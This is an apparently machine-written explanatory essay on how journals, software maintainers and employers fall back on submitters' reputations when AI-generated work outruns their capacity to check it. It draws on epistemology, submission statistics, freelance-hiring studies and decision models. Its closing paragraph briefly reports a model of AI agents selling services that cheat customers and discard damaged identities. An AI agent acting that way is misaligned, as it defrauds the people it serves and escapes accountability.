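# Institutional reputation as a substitute for verifying AI-generated work

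## Checking the work and trusting its source

Institutional reputation is what people expect of a piece of work because of the university, laboratory or company behind it. People have always relied on it when they lacked the time or skill to verify the work, that is, to examine it and find out whether it is correct. This matters more now because journals, preprint servers (sites that post research papers before peer review), open-source software projects and courts receive more AI-generated work than they can examine.

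An open-source maintainer, who decides which changes enter a program, might receive fifty proposed bug fixes in one week. All are tidy and well explained, and any of them might work. Examining one properly takes an hour, and the maintainer has ten hours. The maintainer can examine ten at random and reject the other forty unread, which loses good work, or skim all fifty, which lets bad work in. The maintainer also knows who sent each fix, and it would be odd to ignore this. One comes from a programmer whose last thirty fixes all held up, one from an engineer at the company that designed the relevant chip, one from a newcomer whom a fellow maintainer recommends, and the other forty-seven from strangers.

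An editor with fifty manuscripts or a judge with fifty filings is in much the same position. All of them are recipients, who must decide whether to accept the work. The submitter is the person or organisation that sends the work and is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

A recipient can examine the work or judge its source. Philosophers draw the same distinction when experts disagree and a layperson must assess either the issue or the experts themselves. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks a layperson has little hope of assessing the issue, because that would take much of the experts' own training. The maintainer has the training but runs out of verification capacity, the amount of competent checking a recipient can do in a given time. The maintainer is therefore hardly better placed than a layperson to assess the forty fixes left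 unchecked.

### Why experts depend on work they cannot check

People normally form beliefs by judging the source. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) opens with a list of things its author believes without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburetor rebuilt. Hardwig can imagine gathering the evidence for any one item, but not for all of them in one lifetime. *Society's Choices* (1995), a National Academies volume on ethics in biomedicine, counts scientists among those who take the chemical structure of benzene on faith. According to the historian Steven Shapin, as summarised in Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, members of the Royal Society in 17th-century England decided what to believe largely by deciding what kind of person to trust. They trusted gentlemen, on the theory that a free man had no motive to lie.

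In Hardwig's account of such beliefs, person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not follow A's evidence. But B's reasons show only that A knows the subject, and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of such appeals, however long, is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If a submitter forwards a machine's output without examining it, a recipient who trusts the submitter is relying on someone who has no evidence for it.

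The argument applies among scientists as well as between scientists and the public. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided the analysis, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. The work yielded 47 observations of the particles, of which only 37 passed the team's own tests and counted towards the published result. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig adds that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

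Hardwig went further in a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). As Miller and Freiman summarise it in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, individual scientists know many things only vicariously, by trusting colleagues. Hardwig did not think fear of punishment was a sufficient basis for that trust, since institutions often fail to punish fraud or have no means of doing so. The trust therefore has to rest on colleagues' honesty and competence, which the person relying on them can seldom check.

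Critics answer that people usually do have indirect evidence, such as several reports that agree, signs of sincerity, or a record of successful predictions. *Science Without Trust* (Machery, 2025) instead separates trust from reliance. Trusting a colleague means assuming that they have good reasons for what they report, while relying on one means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager, for example, relies on the team's best hitter, who still misses more often than not. Machery quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral researcher's original data after some exciting first results, and later learned that the data were invented. On Machery's account, the scientist can keep collaborating but should choose collaborators by cues that actually indicate competence and intention.

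This is a good description of what the maintainer needs. It also moves the whole difficulty onto the cues.

### Evidence about the source, and what AI can imitate

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the standard list of cues for a novice who must choose between two rival experts and has no reliable opinion of their own in the field. The five cues, which AI affects very unevenly, are the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

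Arguments lose the most value as evidence of expertise, because a language model can supply them on request, along with a fluent answer to each objection. A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of expertise. Speed and smoothness are even weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing the subject. Like polished prose and technical detail, they are surface signals, which are visible features that people use as a quick guide to quality.

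Agreement is also easy to produce, and here Goldman's treatment is mathematical. Let H be the claim that a fix is sound, and let X(H) mean that reviewer X believes it. How far X's approval should move the recipient depends on a ratio, the chance of approval if the fix is sound divided by the chance of approval if it is not:

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose reviewer X approves 80% of sound fixes and 20% of bad ones. X's approval is then four times as likely for a sound fix as for a bad one. If a second reviewer, Y, has the same rates and checks the fix independently, approval by both is 16 times as likely for a sound fix. But if Y merely follows X, and does so as readily when the fix is bad as when it is sound, Y's approval leaves the ratio at 4. Several favourable reviews from one AI model may add almost as little, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes.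 In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a recipient who treats dependent approvals as separate checks will usually give them too much weight.

Credentials are harder to imitate. AI can write a false CV, but a university can confirm whether it awarded the degree. However, a degree shows only that other experts once found the holder competent, and a competent person can still submit AI output without reading it.

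A disinterested tone does not change a source's interests, which are facts about money and position. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. A recipient who knows who paid for a study therefore has information that its prose cannot disguise.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become plain to everyone later. Few people can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who keeps being right about such claims must have some expertise, even if the novice never learns how it works. AI can fabricate a description of such a record, but it cannot go back and make thirty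 earlier fixes run without trouble for other people. A submitter may have built a real record with AI's help, in which case it is fair evidence of how carefully that person uses AI.

Levy doubts that novices can use these criteria when experts seriously disagree. A car owner can tell that the new brake pads work, but not that the old ones needed replacing. It takes knowledge of the field to tell whether experts agree independently or whether incentives have distorted their judgment. Levy concludes that the criteria only help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. The objection is serious for a judge who hears scientific testimony, and Goldman concedes that a juror cannot look up a witness's record. It is less serious for a maintainer or a journal reviewer, who knows the field and can examine a sample of the work to see whether the cues are reliable.

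### Four ways of relying on others

"Reputation" covers several arrangements that fail in different ways. The engineer from the chip company benefits from institutional reputation. The maintainer knows nothing about the engineer, but expects the company to hire competent people and to care about its name. Research teams make the same inference. Miller and Freiman describe a field study by Wagenknecht (2015), which found that scientists in an interdisciplinary team treated affiliation with a prestigious institution as a sign of credibility. A researcher from such an institution may get more trust for a claim that looks suspect. Miller and Freiman also cite the philosopher Gloria Origgi, who cautions that nobody is sure how closely such indicators track reliability. An institution's reputation also extends to everyone who works there, including people who do careless work.

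Personal reputation belongs to the individual, so the programmer with thirty sound fixes keeps it after changing employers. It is more specific than an employer's name, but even an able newcomer has none.

Vouching can fill that gap when an established person puts their own reputation behind a newcomer or a piece of work, as the fellow maintainer did. Hardwig gives the example of a patient who needs a cardiologist and asks the family doctor which local ones are good. The patient still depends on experts, and now also depends on the family doctor's judgment of them. The value of vouching depends on how much the person vouching knows.

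Journals and courts certify particular pieces of work. When a journal accepts a paper, it tells readers that reviewers examined that paper, whoever wrote it. Courts do something similar with scientific testimony. Under the *Frye* test, which American courts applied from 1923 to 1993, the method behind the testimony had to be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision kept general acceptance as one criterion and added others, including peer review. Goldman points out that judges applying either test draw on the opinions of other experts.

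A certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) cites an audit of one journal issue whose articles carried badges for open data. When the auditors reran the computations, they could fully reproduce only one article in fourteen. The badges rewarded authors for sharing data, but a reader could easily have taken them as evidence that the results would reproduce.

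### What AI changed

Before language models, producing a plausible paper or bug fix took expertise and time, so people with nothing to contribute seldom did it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, calls this effort a rough filter that peer review and the prestige of journals depended on without anyone having planned it. AI removed much of the effort of producing the work but far less of the effort of checking it. According to the essay *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* (2026), a short story takes minutes to generate but hours to read and evaluate.

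Reviewers can keep up only while the number of submissions, multiplied by the time each one takes to check, stays within the hours they have. Submissions have grown at many venues, and some of that growth predates AI. Each check still takes a long time because judging validity is laborious. Ma distinguishes validity, which is whether the evidence supports the claims, from novelty and significance, which a reviewer can often judge provisionally from the abstract and a knowledge of the field. To judge validity, a reviewer has to find each claim and its evidence, recover assumptions the author left out, and test whether the evidence supports the claim. A paper's author works out this structure once, if at all, and every reader who wants to check the paper must rebuild it.

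Ma doubts that better AI alone will make checking work as easy as producing it, for two reasons. Careless or dishonest submitters can keep using weak systems even as the best ones improve. Better writing ability also lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while someone must still check each paper separately, even with better tools. To support the second reason, Ma cites studies in which models produced expert-level work but failed to question it critically, and could not reliably find errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. The second reason is weakest where a computer can do the entire check, as with a formal proof, but most papers, legal briefs and bug reports aren't written in a form that allows this.

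Lovén describes easily produced AI work as a counterfeit of judgment. A model that drafts a peer review predicts what a competent reviewer would conclude, but the text does not guarantee that anyone examined the manuscript. Journals, universities, funders and learned societies are especially vulnerable because they supply trusted judgment. Once imitations circulate widely, these institutions' certificates lose value because they no longer distinguish real judgment from imitation.

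The word "counterfeit" describes the missing check better than it describes the content. AI-generated work is often correct, and the strongest current systems produce first-rate results. A recipient who rejected all of it would lose some of the best submissions along with the worst. Good and bad work are hard to tell apart when both are written in the same competent prose, and knowing that AI wrote a piece is not enough to tell which it is.

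One possible response is to judge work by who submitted it. *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* describes one of several possible outcomes as a period in which people without a known name or someone to vouch for them can no longer publish a story or fix a bug in a program they use. The essay presents this as a guess and says any such tightening would probably be temporary. In the maintainer's queue, it would shut out the forty-seven strangers, including any whose fix was sound.

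## How cheap AI writing outruns checking and weakens older signals

For names to shut out the forty-seven strangers, submissions must first outgrow the time available for checking them, and the surface signals that recipients use to sort them must stop separating good work from bad. Recipients must then turn to the submitter's reputation instead. Studies of journals and preprint servers document the growth in submissions and the failing signals fairly well. The evidence that recipients then turn to reputation is much weaker and comes mostly from online hiring.

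### More submissions, but hardly more reviewing

Few journals let anyone see what they reject, but *Organization Science*, a management journal with its own AI task force, is an exception. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions that the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. This may understate the growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year. The COVID-19 pandemic had raised submissions by 20%.

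The task force scored every abstract with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Such programs make mistakes about individual texts, so the task force reported only totals and used the two years before ChatGPT as a baseline. After ChatGPT's release, abstracts with little or no AI writing became less common. Abstracts with more AI writing made up for that decline and accounted for the growth in the total number of abstracts. The writing also became harder to read. Average Flesch Reading Ease, a score based on the length of sentences and words, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021.

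Manuscripts with a lot of AI writing did badly. The table gives the outcomes that Gartenberg and colleagues report for submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably did not know which manuscripts AI had written, so they seem to have rejected those manuscripts on their merits. But AI may not have made them weak. When the task force compared manuscripts by the same authors, those with more AI writing no longer did significantly worse, which suggests that authors who rely on AI most tend to send weaker papers anyway. Career incentives probably encourage AI-written submissions, which grew faster at business schools that had responded strongly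 to a 2005 ranking based on publications in a short list of journals.

At this journal, human readers still catch most weak manuscripts, usually before they reach a reviewer. But an editor has to look at each one before rejecting it, and the task force calls the current system unsustainable. Heavily AI-written reviews have also become more common. They focus more on theory and less on data than human reviews do, which makes them a poor substitute for checking whether the evidence supports the claims.

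Submissions are rising elsewhere too. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects figures from the largest publishers. Elsevier received about 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Springer Nature reported growth of more than 30%, to 3.1 million. arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, received 284,486 papers in 2025, 14.3% more than the year before. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by only about 4–6% a year. These totals don't measure how much of the growth AI caused, since a publisher can also attract more submissions by launching new journals.

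Reviewing has not grown to match. In data from a major submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Because invitations roughly doubled as the acceptance rate halved, reviewers as a group may be doing about as much work as before, but editors have to ask about twice as often to get it. The decline began long before ChatGPT. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

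### When complex writing became a bad sign

An editor who cannot read everything closely can still glance at the prose, which used to be some guide to how well the author knew the subject. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is still true, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law).

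To detect AI use, the researchers measured how often words occur in abstracts from before 2023, then had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite those abstracts and measured again. They classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording resembled the rewritten versions closely enough, and counted its author as an AI user from then on. These authors went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI.

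Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of the writing with a reversed Flesch score, which rises with longer sentences and words. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found this reversal on all three servers, as well as with other measures of complexity and with promotional language. They found the same result at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of every submission, including the rejected ones, when they used reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers in place of publication.

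Complex prose is now a good sign in some papers and a bad sign in others, and editors often cannot tell which papers are which. As the share of AI-assisted papers grows, complexity becomes less useful for sorting submissions. It was never a very dependable guide. At *Organization Science*, editors were slightly less likely to reject manuscripts with simpler prose, and the journal's task force counts readable writing as good writing.

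The study cannot establish that AI use caused the reversal. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those with weaker results may have been more eager to use it. The detector works only on abstracts and almost certainly misses people who edit the AI's text heavily, so the AI-assisted group probably contains too many careless users. Preprints in the sample had at most eighteen months to get published. The data also end in June 2024, before the first reasoning models, and the pattern may differ for work done with today's much stronger systems.

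Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors and reviewers may increasingly rely on an author's pedigree and institution instead. This is a prediction, and they did not measure whether editors gave more weight to affiliation after ChatGPT's release. Prestige bias in peer review is older than AI, so finding it today would not confirm that AI had made it worse. If the prediction is right, this shift would hurt many of the people AI helped most. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who more often write in a second language, increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the preprint server.

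### What employers did when cover letters lost their value

Online hiring is a better test because a platform can record what each applicant sent and whom the employer chose. The applicant is the submitter and the employer is the recipient. Employers are also short of time. On Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short remote jobs, they get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

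On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job post. The company gave no advance notice, offered the tool only to workers on certain paid plans, and did not let employers see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5 million cover letters submitted over eight months for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They scored how well each letter was tailored by counting the distinctive words it shared with the job post.

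Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations, and the workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most. Before the launch, workers with well-tailored letters were more likely to get a callback, meaning the employer contacted them for a private chat. Afterward, tailoring's correlation with callbacks fell by 51% and its correlation with job offers fell by 79%, although workers wrote only 17% of letters with the tool. Other AI tools may have contributed, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch.

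Employers could also consider a worker's review score, which the platform calculates from past ratings. The correlation between an applicant's rank on this score and callbacks rose by 5%. This is the best direct evidence that recipients turn to reputation when writing loses its value as a signal, but it is easy to misread.

By a rough calculation from the estimates of Cui and colleagues, the 5% rise for reputation was nearly as large in percentage points as the 51% fall for letters, because employers had relied far more heavily on the score to begin with. A letter one standard deviation more tailored than average went with a callback rate about 0.8 percentage points higher before the tool and 0.4 points higher after it. Ranking one standard deviation higher went with a rate about 6.4 points higher before and 6.8 points higher after.

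However, the score also determines the order in which employers see the applications. Employers who stopped reading letters and worked down the list from the top would produce the same rise without considering reputation. The correlation between rank and job offers did not rise at all, so reputation gained only a little weight, and only in deciding who got a conversation.

### How well a record can replace the lost signal

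Whether it makes sense to rely on reputation depends on how much an employer can learn from it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated how much employers valued customised proposals for coding jobs on the same platform. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more customised than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Customised proposals took effort to write, and workers who put in that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models became widely used, employers' willingness to pay for customisation fell sharply, and customisation no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

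To estimate what employers lose, Galdin and Silbert built a model based on Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. Each worker knows their own ability and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is less of a burden for more able workers, so they put in more of it and on average send better proposals. The employer sees the bid, the proposal and the worker's public profile, but not ability or effort. Employers can learn from a good proposal only because weaker workers do not find it worthwhile to write one. If writing takes no effort, everyone can send a good proposal, and employers learn nothing from it.

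Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before language models. Proposal quality had a correlation of 0.55 with workers' estimated ability. Workers' visible profiles, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without any signal from proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage once employers had little besides price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5%.

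These results come from a simulation of an extreme case, in which written applications are worthless and employers find no new way to screen people. In practice, an employer could hold a live test, or hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest, as Galdin suggests in the Tuck School of Business article. An employer could also stop asking for letters. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) points out that such requirements take up applicants' time even when they contribute little to selection. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues saw no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, at least in the first months. They warn that this might not hold for people applying for a first job or to a college, who have no ratings to rely on.

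The 3% figure also applies to one kind of reputation, built from clients' ratings. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) studied a stricter kind at Kaggle, a data-science competition site that awards medals for predictions scored against hidden answers. Competitors may use AI, but a polished entry with wrong predictions still loses. Across 444,698 participations, recent medals kept most of their predictive value after ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, one medal less than a year old was associated with a finish about 10 to 12 percentile points higher in the next competition. Older medals added almost nothing in either period. Even an index that gave recent medals more weight explained only about 5% of the differences in performance within a competition. A track record can therefore stay informative when AI makes work easy to produce, if every item in it passed a real test, but it becomes outdated quickly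 and explains little of the outcome.

### Why some clients now care less about reputation

On Upwork, another large freelance marketplace, reputation has lost some of its influence. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They predicted how many contracts each worker would win in a quarter using the worker's self-description, education and employment, ratings and feedback, and hourly rate. To find out how much each of these four mattered, they ran the prediction with every combination of them and averaged the difference each one made. They then compared jobs that AI can largely do, such as translation, with jobs it hardly affects, such as music production, before and after ChatGPT's release.

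In the jobs most exposed to AI, the three kinds of information about the worker's quality together contributed 7.8% less to predicted demand relative to unexposed jobs. Ratings and feedback alone contributed 2.9% less, and price contributed 1.1% more. In the last year of the data, the combined decline reached 10.1%.

Part of this is arithmetic, because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 7%. But that would not explain why price came to matter more. Siddiq and Zhang also found that, in exposed jobs, workers with strong profiles lost some of their lead over the rest, and clients were moving towards cheaper workers by the last year. They think AI is making workers more interchangeable. If a mediocre translator with AI does nearly as well as an excellent one, clients have little reason to pay for the excellent one's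 record. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* notes that Siddiq and Zhang cannot fully separate a change in how clients judge workers from a change in the jobs clients post.

This result and the seemingly opposite one from Freelancer.com can both hold. A record's value depends on how much a recipient can learn from it beyond what the application reveals, and on how much the differences between submitters matter for the finished work. When AI makes everyone's letters look alike, the record becomes more useful relative to the letter. When AI also does much of the job, workers differ less, and letters and records can both lose influence to price. Cui and colleagues studied the months after a letter-writing tool was introduced, while Siddiq and Zhang covered more than three years in which AI took over more of the work. Siddiq and Zhang also counted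 contracts, and Cui and colleagues found no greater role for reputation in job offers either, only in callbacks.

The value of a submitter's reputation to a journal or software project depends on whether AI has evened out the quality of submissions. A client may be happy with a good-enough translation that costs less, but an editor saves no money by publishing a paper that turns out to be wrong. If some submitters check AI output and others forward it unread, a record of careful work should remain valuable even when everyone has the same tools.

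### Why good editing may not be enough

Employers can fall back on price, but most journals have to ration the time of unpaid reviewers. Achim uses a mathematical model of researchers, an editor and reviewers to study what would happen if the editor rationed that time as well as possible.

In the model, researchers know how good their own projects are, but the editor does not. The editor can see each paper's scope, which is how ambitious and extensive the researcher chose to make it. Greater scope takes more work, and AI reduces that work. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope, aiming to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the reviewers' available hours. Researchers want deeper review because it turns their private claims into established results. Reviewers are volunteers who decide how much time to give based on how much verified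 knowledge an average hour of reviewing produces.

Reviewing time achieves most when it goes to good projects, so the editor uses scope to identify them. This works only while researchers with weak projects do not find it worthwhile to inflate their papers. Let *v* be the value that a weak researcher gets from review and *c* the cost of producing the paper, with H for the kind of paper meant for strong researchers and L for the kind meant for weak ones. Weak researchers will not imitate strong ones as long as

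$$v_H - v_L \le c_H - c_L$$

A weak researcher has reason to imitate ambitious papers when the gain exceeds the extra effort. Suppose the gain is 5 and the effort is 6, so imitation isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the effort to 2, it becomes worthwhile. The editor can reduce the gain to 2 by having reviewers examine ambitious papers less thoroughly and modest ones more thoroughly, but this moves reviewers away from the papers where they would achieve most. The editor can instead require enough additional scope to raise the effort to 5, but reviewers then have to check the extra material. As the effort of writing approaches zero, keeping the gain at 5 would eventually take more reviewing time than any journal has.

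Achim proves that once work is easy enough to produce, making it even easier cannot increase the knowledge that an ideal editor gets from a fixed number of reviewing hours, and may reduce it. When reviewers' time achieves less, they volunteer less of it, which reduces that knowledge further. In a simple version of the model where 1% more reviewing time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, this response makes the initial loss about a third larger. The losses don't require a flood of submissions, since the number of researchers in the model stays the same. The decline can level off if the editor stops distinguishing strong papers from weak ones.

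The damage arises because the editor cannot observe quality directly. If the editor could, inflating a paper would gain a weak researcher nothing, and the editor could assign each hour of review to the paper where it would achieve most. Making papers easier to produce would then leave verified knowledge and the supply of reviewing time the same or higher.

Achim does not estimate how easy papers must become to produce before the decline begins, and society might still gain overall because each paper would take less work. The proof also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to review, which looks like its most doubtful assumption as AI improves. Achim shows that better checking tools would increase both verified knowledge and the time that reviewers volunteer. A submission fee that rises with a paper's scope could also discourage imitation, but a flat fee would not, because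 it is the same for every paper.

Another remedy in the model is to give the editor, before review, reliable information about quality that submitters cannot manipulate. Achim mentions evidence about a paper's methods as an example. The name of the author or institution is easier to obtain, because the editor already has it. It would help only if it distinguished good papers from bad ones better than the papers' scope does, and if people with weak papers could not attach it to their work.

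## When a name can stand in for a check

When a source has a good reputation, its earlier work is evidence that a new piece is good too, which gives the recipient a reason to check less. The source also has a reputation to lose if the new piece is bad, but that risk encourages it to be careful only while somebody is still checking.

### Whose work is worth checking

Suppose a maintainer gives a proposed fix a probability *p* of being sound before examining it. This probability is the maintainer's prior, and for an unread fix it rests largely on who sent it. Accepting a sound fix gains *V*, accepting a bad one loses *L*, and rejecting a fix gains nothing. A check costs *c* and always reveals whether the fix is sound. The maintainer's options are then worth, on average:

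- accepting unread: $pV-(1-p)L$
- rejecting unread: $0$
- checking, and accepting only if the fix is sound: $pV-c$

The maintainer should accept the fix unread if the harm that checking would prevent, (1−*p*)*L*, is less than *c*, and reject it unread if the good work that checking would save, *pV*, is less than *c*. If neither condition holds, the maintainer should check. If both hold, checking is the worst choice, and the maintainer should accept the fix when *p* is above *L*/(*V*+*L*) and reject it when *p* is below.

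Suppose a sound fix is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −20. The prior probability that a fix is sound is 0.80 if it comes from the programmer with a long record and 0.40 if it comes from a newcomer.

| Option | Known programmer (*p* = 0.80) | Newcomer (*p* = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | 4 | −8 |
| Reject unread | 0 | 0 |
| Check at a cost of 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Check at a cost of 6 | 2 | −2 |

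When a check costs 3, the maintainer should check both fixes. When it costs 6, the maintainer should accept the programmer's fix and reject the newcomer's without reading either, even though the fixes are the same as before. Once the cost passes *VL*/(*V*+*L*), about 6.7 here, no fix is worth checking, and the maintainer should accept fixes from anyone with a prior above two-thirds and reject the rest.

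The burden of a check includes the other work the maintainer could have done in that time, so it rises as the queue grows, even if each check takes as long as before. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same rule for readers of research papers and shows how easier writing increases this burden when readers' attention is fixed. In the example above, readers check sources with priors between 0.30 and 0.85 when the burden is 3, but only those between 0.60 and 0.70 when it is 6. As the range narrows, readers dismiss more work by unknown authors without reading it and accept more work by established authors without checking it. In the limit, readers still check as many papers as before, but the share they check approaches zero, and reputation alone decides the rest. Achim's editor faces similar pressure on attention but sorts papers by scope instead of by source.

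The squeeze reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. In one of Kuhle's examples, the attention needed for a check falls twice as fast as the effort of writing. By the time writing takes half as much effort as before, readers can once again check every paper, whoever wrote it. Whether checking or writing gets easier faster will differ between fields, and Kuhle does not measure it.

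Factories have long used a version of this rule. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a manufacturer can accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect every unit from new or distrusted ones until their quality improves. In 1986, the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a threshold for choosing between no inspection and full inspection, based partly on the cost of inspecting one item. Full inspection also gives new suppliers a chance to earn trust, which newcomers don't get when their work goes unread.

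The rule counts only the value of the fix at hand, but a check also teaches the maintainer about the sender. In an extreme case, 40% of newcomers always send sound fixes and the rest never do. If a sound fix is worth 10 and checking takes effort worth 6, checking a newcomer's first fix loses 2 on average. But there is a 40% chance that the check identifies someone whose next fix the maintainer can accept unread, for a gain of 10. That adds 4 on average, which more than makes up for the loss if the newcomer sends even one more fix. Other projects can also use the newcomer's record without doing the check themselves, so each project has too little reason to check.

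The right amount of trust also depends on how much harm bad work can do. If a bad fix could expose users' passwords and cost 100 instead of 20, accepting the known programmer's fix unread would lose 12 on average, so the maintainer should check it even at a cost of 6. Checks that miss some errors change the calculation less than one might expect. Kuhle shows that even with such checks, readers would check a narrower range of authors as attention became scarcer.

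The most doubtful assumption is that the prior, an author's reputation, stays accurate. Kuhle treats it as fixed and suggests that it might come from work published before the flood of AI research. An author who stopped checking would keep that reputation in the model even as their papers got worse.

### Why trusted submitters still need auditing

A reputational stake is what a submitter or sponsor loses if the work turns out to be bad. In a 2026 column for Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton professor Kessler argues that this stake is why letters of recommendation can stay useful despite AI, while cover letters cannot. Recommendations were already easy to write, and many recommenders use a template. They carry weight because an employer will ignore the next letter from someone who recommended a mediocre candidate.

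Kessler and Sara Heller tested the value of letters of recommendation for young people who had worked in New York City's summer employment programme. They randomly chose who would be eligible for a letter and wrote the letters themselves from a short survey of supervisors. Receiving one raised earnings by an estimated 4.9% over four years. The supervisors hardly had to write anything, so the letters' value cannot have come from the effort of writing. But the result does not show that the supervisors were honest because they feared for their reputations, since few of them would ever have dealt with the employers who later read the letters.

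For someone submitting AI-generated work, the stake matters only if it makes them check the output first. Let *e* be the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that someone catches the error after submission, *R* the reputational loss if they do, and *k* the cost of checking beforehand. If the submitter's own check would find the error, it is worthwhile only when

$$e \times d \times R > k$$

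With an error chance of 0.3, a loss of 50 and a checking cost of 2, the left-hand side is 15*d*, so the submitter will check only if others catch more than about 13% of errors. If the submitter's own check finds two-thirds of errors, others must catch more than 20%, because checking then protects the submitter's name less.

This conflicts with the advice to accept trusted work unread. A submitter who checks everything sends only sound fixes, so the prior approaches 1 and another check seems pointless. But if every recipient reasons this way and nobody else catches the errors, *d* falls to zero. The submitter can then save 2 on every fix by forwarding the output unread, and 30% of the fixes will be bad. Their average value to the maintainer falls from 10 to 1. Ending audits because a submitter is trusted therefore removes the reason to trust them, and makes the maintainer slow to notice the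 bad fixes.

The maintainer can avoid this by committing to check some trusted submissions at random. At a cost of 6 per check, checking 14% of them costs an average of 0.84 per submission, far less than the 9 it protects. The maintainer has to keep checking even though the checks will almost never find anything. Other people can do some of the checking. For example, users will notice if a fix crashes their program, but a false claim in a little-read paper may never be found.

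*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) recommends random audits of accepted papers and predicts that even a low audit rate will deter authors from submitting fragile results. With the numbers above, this holds only for authors who have a great deal to lose. If audits catch 1% of errors, checking is worthwhile only if the reputational loss exceeds 667. The paper also recommends that journals publish audit results as corrections, without punishing anyone. This is fairer to honest authors but reduces the loss that is supposed to deter the others.

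A stronger reputation does not guarantee more careful work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets in which AI agents sell services and can replace a damaged identity with a new one, though not entirely freely. Under some conditions, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting because the potential gain grows faster than the potential loss. The model also includes a financial deposit that agents forfeit for misconduct, and a larger deposit can lead honest agents to put less effort into quality.

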